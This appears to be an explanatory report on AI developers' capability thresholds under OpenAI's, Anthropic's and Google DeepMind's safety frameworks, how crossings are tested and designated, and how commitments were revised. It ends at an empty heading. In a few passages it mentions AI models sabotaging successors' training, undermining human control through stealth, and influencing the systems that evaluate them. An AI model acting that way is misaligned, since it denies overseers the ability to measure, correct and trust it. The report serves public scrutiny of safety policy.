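# Whether AI developers keep to their own capability thresholds when their models cross them in quick succession

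## What a capability threshold commits a developer to

A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said it will take specific measures. These abilities include helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Developers set out their thresholds in public documents called safety frameworks, which also list the safeguards each threshold calls for and the procedure for judging whether those safeguards are good enough. The two oldest are the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

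For their first two years, these documents dealt mostly with models that nobody had built yet. Then, on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Meeting a threshold triggers duties, and a company breaks its commitment only if it fails to carry them out, so neither statement was an admission of a breach.

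### The if-then commitment

A developer that sets a capability threshold makes a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to implement them.

The primer's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if" part must be exact enough to test, so it specifies the user as well as the model. The user has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model has the capability if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

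The "then" part covers both access and storage. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. It may store the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Neither protection is enough alone, because users get around refusal training with jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that lead the model to answer dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can remove that training entirely. A developer that cannot manage both protections should not release the model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since a developer that waits for the finished model may have nowhere safe to keep it.

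Depending on the framework, a commitment of this kind can apply before the developer trains a model further, before its own staff use the model, or before customers get it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. The *Preparedness Framework* itself applies the Critical duty "irrespective of deployment plans." Some dangers arise before release, since thieves can take weights from a laboratory and a model skilled at attacking computers could take unauthorized actions during training.

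Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research carries a looser duty. Anthropic reaches it when AI could replace its researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company then commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it expressly does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic mostly promised an effort at this threshold, whereas OpenAI promised a result (risk sufficiently minimized), and this difference matters a good deal in judging whether either company kept its promise.

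### Why a condition and not a ceiling

A simpler rule would be a ceiling that bars developers from building any model with a given dangerous ability. Developers preferred a condition partly because a ceiling would also give up the benefits of these abilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps the people who patch them as well as the people who exploit them, and OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the same areas in which it tracks danger.

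Disagreement about timing was another reason for making commitments conditional. People who think dangerous models are close and people who think they are decades away can sign the same conditional, because the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond some testing. A condition also gives a company something to plan for. The first goal listed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where one of the people who developed the idea in 2023 looks back on it, is to "create forcing functions" for developers. A company that has called it unsafe to train a model with ability X without safeguard Y has a reason to build Y in time. Some evidence suggests this worked. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready, though that is the company's own account. Conditions also suit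 developers commercially, since a company can hope to meet them and keep selling.

Most thresholds therefore permit crossing. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as both the company's most capable broadly deployed model and its first at that level. The rule allowed this if the safeguards were sufficient. Even the first version of OpenAI's framework, which barred further development of any model scoring "critical," used the score measured after safeguards were applied.

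Some critics want thresholds to constrain developers more. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treats them as one of the few barriers between the public and a truly dangerous model, and argues that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Under the frameworks as written, however, a developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold unless it judges its own safeguards inadequate.

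### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023. Anthropic put the first RSP into effect on September 19, 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed, "in the extreme," not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

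The updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks differ in content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had conditions for halting deployment but not development. These counts predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause.

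When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a safety framework. Only developers that have published a framework can be accused of breaching one. Lawmakers have since somewhat narrowed this gap between companies with and without frameworks, drawing on the voluntary frameworks for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules under the EU AI Act.

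### Crossing, designation and breach

Public discussion often confuses crossings, designations and breaches, which can happen months apart, and sometimes not all three happen. A crossing occurs when a model, or a developer's rate of progress, meets the threshold. A designation is the developer's formal statement that this has happened. A breach occurs when the developer fails to do what its framework required at the crossing. The Seoul commitments add to the confusion by using "breached" for a threshold that a model has only reached.

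Astra illustrates the gap between crossing a threshold and being designated as Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It made the designation more than three weeks later, after further tests. Nobody can say on which day Astra acquired the capability, and OpenAI did not wait to find out before pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends this sort of buffer, in which the "then" part of a commitment takes effect once tests suggest that the capability is near. Google had done something similar in spring 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had triggered an early-warning alert for cyberattack skills and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards before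 any model reached the critical level.

Anthropic's case is stranger because its designation could be seen as either early or late. The company made its November 10 determination based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, which reported its judgment that its newest release did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers the company's rate of progress as well as any single model. But on November 6, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's investigation of Anthropic, that the company had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted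 report.

### Four ways the promise can fail

A threshold promise can fail because the developer does not notice the crossing, adds safeguards that are late or too weak, changes the rule first, or ignores the rule. Each failure has a different remedy and takes different evidence to detect.

A crossing is hardest for outsiders to detect when the developer has not noticed it. A model that seems to lack an ability in testing may show it when someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, and the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. In a filing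 of November 2, the company acknowledged that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, because declaring one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether a company had missed a crossing or avoided noticing it.

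Safeguards can be too late, if they take longer to build than the capability takes to arrive, or too weak. Whether they are too weak is easier to dispute, because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached and, at OpenAI, the people who apply the phrase work for the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If approved safeguards later fail, critics will call it a breach, the company will call it a reasonable judgment that turned out badly, and the text alone may not settle who is right.

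A developer that changes the rule first need not breach it. All twelve of the frameworks METR surveyed provide for their own revision, which is reasonable in a field this young. The RSP went through nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, and five of the nine date from 2026. Many of the changes were small, but a larger one came in February 2026, when Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had given up its pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." OpenAI's framework has a competitor clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable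 safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must announce the adjustment publicly.

A developer that lowers a requirement before its model arrives has complied with the version in force. People who relied on the earlier version may still feel cheated, with some reason. Williams and Freund side with Anthropic on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. This is a fair defense of the revision, but in making it they also concede that Anthropic would probably not have kept its original promise under pressure.

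The plainest failure is to ignore the rule, and the confirmed examples are minor. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its first year under the RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in other evaluations it had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. The public knows of these lapses because Anthropic disclosed them, which is to its credit, but it is unclear how anyone would learn of a lapse that a company wanted to hide.

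### Crossings from May 2025 to November 2026

Developers rarely say explicitly that a model has crossed a threshold. Several entries below record a precaution or a warning, and only the last two record an explicit designation.

| Date | Developer | Event | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of weights | Precaution | Newman and colleagues |
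| June 2025 | OpenAI | Describes its models as approaching High in biology | Warning | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity | Treated as crossed | OpenAI |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Not ruled out | OpenAI |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Declares Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Designated | OpenAI |
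| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Declares its automated-research threshold met, on expected progress | Designated | Zinner |

The last two entries are ten weeks apart and come from direct competitors, each of which had reserved some freedom to consider the other's conduct. For each company, the question is whether it had done what its framework then required by the time its model crossed the threshold, and whether that framework still required as much as the company had originally promised.

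## How the thresholds are worded

Judging whether a developer kept its promise requires knowing what it counted as crossing a threshold, and developers revise that wording often enough that the version matters. When OpenAI designated Astra in September 2026, it was using the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI (2026) had said in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's RSP reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026.

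### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical level in each. High covers abilities that significantly worsen an existing danger, and Critical covers those that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent." Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

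In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, such as smallpox. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological agent from start to finish without human involvement.

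In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets," or automate the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. Critical has two alternative conditions, and a model needs to meet only one:

- Equipped with tools and working "without human intervention," it can find and build zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for "many hardened real-world critical systems." A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
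- It can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In AI self-improvement, High means that the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a large speedup in progress. The speedup would have to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, or about four weeks, and continue at that pace for several months.

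All three Critical levels require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it has considerable influence over how long a halt would last.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The two weapons levels are called CB-1 and CB-2 for short, although the policy does not number them.

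A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace a specialist on a well-resourced team developing new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic suggests that only hundreds of specialists in the world have the expertise to develop such a weapon, and has in mind a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

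The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mostly to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors.

The automated-research threshold nominally covers any field in which fast progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently assesses only AI research. There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without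 significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff or computing power, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

### What a doubling of progress means

Under the acceleration route, Anthropic compares progress with two baselines, the rate it would have expected without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Suppose that the company would have expected an index of AI capability to rise by 10 points a year without those contributions. The threshold would then be 20 points a year. If an earlier run of models had gained 12 points a year without them, the threshold would be 24.

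Anthropic's example multiplies gains, which can make the threshold look higher than it is. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If every ninefold scaleup adds 10 points to the index, an 81-fold scaleup adds 20, twice the gain of a normal year.

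Whether the threshold is met depends on the cause of the progress as well as on reaching 20 points. Ten of those points are extra progress. The company has a clear case for declaring the threshold met if automation explains eight of them, but not if automation explains one and a new data center explains nine. Between these cases, the company has to decide what "substantially" means, since the policy sets no minimum share. It only has to find the explanation plausible, which is a fairly low standard of proof.

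AI could even double the pace of research without meeting the threshold. If good ideas became harder to find, progress without AI might fall from 10 points a year to 5, and AI tools might bring it back to 10. Researchers would then be advancing twice as fast as they would without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic made clear in version 3.4 that it would not count a case like this, in which overall progress is steady or slowing, because the trend might continue. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.

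Doubling researchers' productivity is different again, as Anthropic warns in a footnote. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and people who can design twice as many experiments cannot run twice as many on the same chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research labor multiplied by computing power:

progress ∝ √(labor × compute)

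If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and computing power stays the same, progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The index then gains about 14 points a year, well short of the threshold of 20. Labor alone would have to quadruple to reach it. If labor and computing power both doubled, progress would double too, but each would have contributed equally. Anthropic would then have to decide whether an equal share was substantial.

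The square root is an assumption, since the policy gives no formula. If labor mattered less, and progress rose only with its 0.3 power, productivity would have to increase about tenfold. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has doubled its researchers' productivity and still be far from the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the name Critical Capability Levels for its main thresholds, the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are five:

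- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."
- **Cyberattacks:** the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on the same scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with the same result. Google DeepMind describes this level as exploratory.
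- **Research acceleration:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result.
- **Research automation:** the model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels below these, for harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

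Google DeepMind defines its misuse levels by expected harm, whereas OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by the tasks a model can do. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a hardened system. To decide whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale," Google DeepMind must also estimate who would use it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A threshold based on harm is closer to what the public cares about, but much harder for outsiders to check.

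*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the model's safety documents, quotes Google as saying it could not rule out that Argon without mitigations was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. A company could write that about a model that had crossed a threshold or about one still some way below it.

### Words that leave the decision to the company

Applying the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" takes several judgments, because OpenAI puts no number on "many" and does not define "hardened." When OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, it described expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, alongside benchmark results. Those could be counted as only two systems, or as many, since such software runs on a vast number of machines. OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, which was the more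 cautious choice, but the same wording would have allowed it to wait for a third or a tenth system.

The phrase "without human intervention" is flexible too. OpenAI's summary in the same announcement describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step," which sounds looser because a person could still choose the target, set up the tools and step in occasionally. The announcement also drops the word "tool-augmented" from its list of conditions, although the summary keeps the idea with "the right tools and access."

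Critics saw some of these problems early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the High cybersecurity level "pretty vague" and objects to its reliance on automation, because AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. It also describes the Critical level as "extremely high." OpenAI declared that this level had been met less than a year and a half after publishing the definition.

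The phrase "observe or expect" gives Anthropic control over timing. The RSP does not specify how far ahead the company may look or how confident it must be. If the index is rising by 14 points a year and Anthropic expects 20 next year, it can declare the threshold met now, or wait on the grounds that nobody has observed 20.

Anthropic relied on the forward-looking half of the phrase for its November designation. According to Zinner, an earlier version of its stock-market filing had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The wording allows either date because a company can meet the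 condition based on what it expects to happen.

Loose wording is defensible, since a rigid definition written in 2023 would probably be outdated by now. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it concedes that the automated-research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." When it stopped using prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too soon. OpenAI likewise treats test scores as one input to a "holistic judgment."

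How well flexible wording works depends on who applies it, however, and at each company those people are mostly insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports most of the April changes but criticizes the framework for still depending on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic when they decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

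### Why the companies' thresholds are not comparable

The definitions in the three frameworks do not support ranking companies by which thresholds they have crossed, even though the frameworks cover similar dangers and their levels have similar names.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a new one, or makes an agent without people | CB-1: helps people with basic training obtain and use weapons. CB-2: replaces rare expertise in new weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
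| Cyberattacks | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws widely, or runs novel attacks alone | No threshold | Helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm |
| Pace of AI progress | Critical: five times the 2024 pace for several months | Twice the pace without significant AI help, observed or expected | Substantially faster than historical rates |
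| Replacing researchers | Critical: a superhuman research-scientist agent | All research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Any team improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

The gap is easiest to see in the pace of AI progress. If the index rose 10 points in 2024, and that is also its normal yearly pace without AI, then Anthropic's threshold is 20 points a year and OpenAI's Critical level, judged by pace alone, is 50. A company gaining 30 points a year because of automation would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be well short of OpenAI's. Tripling the pace would surely count as "substantially accelerating" under Google DeepMind's wording, but so might a 50 percent increase.

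The thresholds also differ in when they can be met. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that people have already used the model to speed up progress, and OpenAI's measure of pace requires several months of faster progress, while Anthropic may act on a forecast. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. A month later, Anthropic declared its threshold met. Anthropic may well have been further along, but the two statements alone cannot establish that, because Google was describing the present and Anthropic was partly making a forecast.

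The biological thresholds differ in a less obvious way. A model that could run a robotic laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen with no human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level, which covers regulated agents as well as new ones. It would not reach Anthropic's CB-2, which covers only new weapons, although it might reach CB-1. The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Anthropic, judging by its definition of CB-2, appears to use the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline at least stops a company from arguing that each new model adds only a little to the last.

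Companies also differ in what they require once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during development for a model at its Critical level. When a model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks, the company must judge the security of the model's weights adequate before developing it further, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for release outside the company.

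### Anthropic's missing cybersecurity threshold

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* described an "emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds." The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Yet none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current RSP is for cybersecurity, so no level of skill at helping human attackers would count as a crossing. A model that was very good at hacking could still fall under the misalignment threshold if Anthropic gave it sensitive access and it could plausibly sabotage the company's work.

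Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Anthropic limited it to a select group of trusted organizations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for this. Version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, clarified that Anthropic might pause development or deployment even when none of its commitments about competitors required it to.

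Google later released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts at first, and OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before widening access. The three companies' precautions were broadly similar, but OpenAI took them after declaring that Astra had crossed a threshold, Google after reporting that it could not rule out that Argon was approaching one, and Anthropic without having a cybersecurity threshold in its RSP. Anthropic could therefore have reversed its restraint with Mythos Preview without breaching such a threshold, which made that restraint more voluntary than OpenAI's with Astra.

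## How a developer judges whether a model has crossed

The wording of the thresholds leaves much to the company's judgment, so the reliability of a designation depends on the procedure behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. They pick a version of the model to test, run automated tests, bring in experts for slower trials, compare the results with the threshold, review the conclusion internally, and decide. A company can miss a crossing at any of these stages.

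### Choosing what to test, and when

A developer that tests only finished models may discover a dangerous ability long after it appeared. Anthropic therefore tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Different snapshots did best in different subjects, so Anthropic combined the highest scores any of them achieved, which if anything overstates what a single version can do.

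OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance. It tests a model earlier in development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A model that improved faster than OpenAI had forecast could therefore cross a threshold before anyone tested it.

Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It does another full assessment of a later version only if that version has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The company may skip the assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers.

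Even a well-timed test can go out of date, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. OpenAI therefore treats any round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Automated tests and expert trials

OpenAI starts with "scalable evaluations," automated tests it can run on every model. Each has an "indicative threshold," a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can request a "deep dive," such as a laboratory study or a trial in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

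The biology results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) show how hard such scores are to interpret. A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice, and none of the scores translates directly into that. ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software, did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although all the models beat the average human score of 40 percent. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat the other models but fell short of the median score of 19 PhD scientists. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, every model beat a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus answers.

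Expert trials are a more direct test, because people can try whole tasks and judge how useful the help would be. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent. They found that it answered questions about as well as a subject expert but did worse on tasks that required tools, possibly because of technical glitches. It also got details wrong, which could have set a moderately experienced person back by months. The specialists expected graduate students with laboratory experience to benefit most, and thought that a real beginner would still need practical skills.

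Trials like this are small and easily disrupted. While SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product's behavior apparently changed. On two sets of questions, the model started answering after a single step of about 15 seconds when it should have searched and calculated at length, and it scored below OpenAI's older model o3. On ten other questions that required a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. A reviewer who saw only the results from the first two sets could have concluded that the new model was less capable than o3.

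Automated tests and expert trials can also give conflicting results. Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.5, across a set of biology tasks, but in a trial of how much each model helped experts, it was slightly less useful and led to a slightly higher number of critical errors. Anthropic judged that neither model had crossed its next biological threshold, partly because the protocols that people produced with either model's help still contained errors that made them unworkable.

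### From test results to a decision

The company then has to compare its evidence with the wording of the threshold. This can be the weakest step, because some thresholds describe events that nobody can reproduce in a test. For example, a model crossed the biological threshold that Anthropic then called CBRN-4 if it could raise a second-tier state bioweapons program to the level of a first-tier one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of who the relevant actors were and which abilities they lacked, partly because it could not get the information. Even a perfect measurement of the model's biology skills would not have provided that understanding.

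After testing, developers review the evidence internally. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic's testing teams wrote a report, a separate team criticized it, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the RSP made the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads a similar report and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. Reviewers can catch bad reasoning, but they start with the evidence the testers chose to collect, so they may miss an ability that nobody tested.

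Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer when the model is close to it, as Anthropic noted in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), and release schedules may not allow the extra time. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff worked under time pressure and used the model to fix the testing software and analyze the results. The company did not think this had caused a significant problem, but it warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems used to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

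### Two burdens of proof

A developer can establish that a model has crossed a threshold by showing that it has the relevant ability. Ruling out a crossing is harder, because a model that has the ability may still fail a test if the testers use it badly. For many models near a threshold, the developer can do neither, so its judgment depends heavily on which conclusion the framework treats as the default.

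In 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic explained the second condition when it first strengthened its safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the main duties apply to models that reach High or Critical capability. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards before making a formal determination. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and end the assessment.

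The choice of default affects what counts as a breach. Suppose a company releases a model with its ordinary safeguards when the evidence on whether the model has crossed the threshold is evenly balanced. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the release would be a breach, because the company had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under OpenAI's rule, a critic would have to show that the model had reached the threshold, using evidence that is mostly held by OpenAI.

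### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Both companies soon had models that they could not place above or below a threshold. Anthropic had expected this. It judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, but the model had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the stronger safeguards its policy required at that threshold, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

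That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tested. Anthropic still had not determined whether the model required ASL-3, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that they were unnecessary. Although it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic had to rule out that the model needed ASL-4, the next level up.

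OpenAI did much the same in July when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that he could not be sure either, but that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same reason.

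OpenAI argued that a series of minor improvements could carry a model past the High threshold, because its earlier models had already been close to it.

These were good decisions on the evidence available. Both companies had the stronger safeguards in place at release, so neither depended on having judged correctly whether its model had crossed the threshold. But outsiders can't tell from these decisions when either company's models crossed, or whether these particular models did. Caution was also relatively easy, because the companies could add safeguards and still release their products. It would be much harder at a threshold that required a company to stop development.

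Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* instead gave each critical level an "alert threshold" to flag that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) puts these thresholds significantly below the critical levels. If a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next tests will reach the critical level. This assumption is safe only if abilities improve fairly smoothly. A sudden jump could carry a model past both the alert threshold and the critical level between two rounds of testing, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps in capability.

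Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level, but it responded to the model's cyberattack alert partly by testing more often. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying that revisions "in the next few months" might reach that level. They want thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty.

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. When successive models all set off the alert, it no longer shows how close the latest one is to the critical level. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company reset an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also lets the company turn off a warning.

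### What a small test can prove

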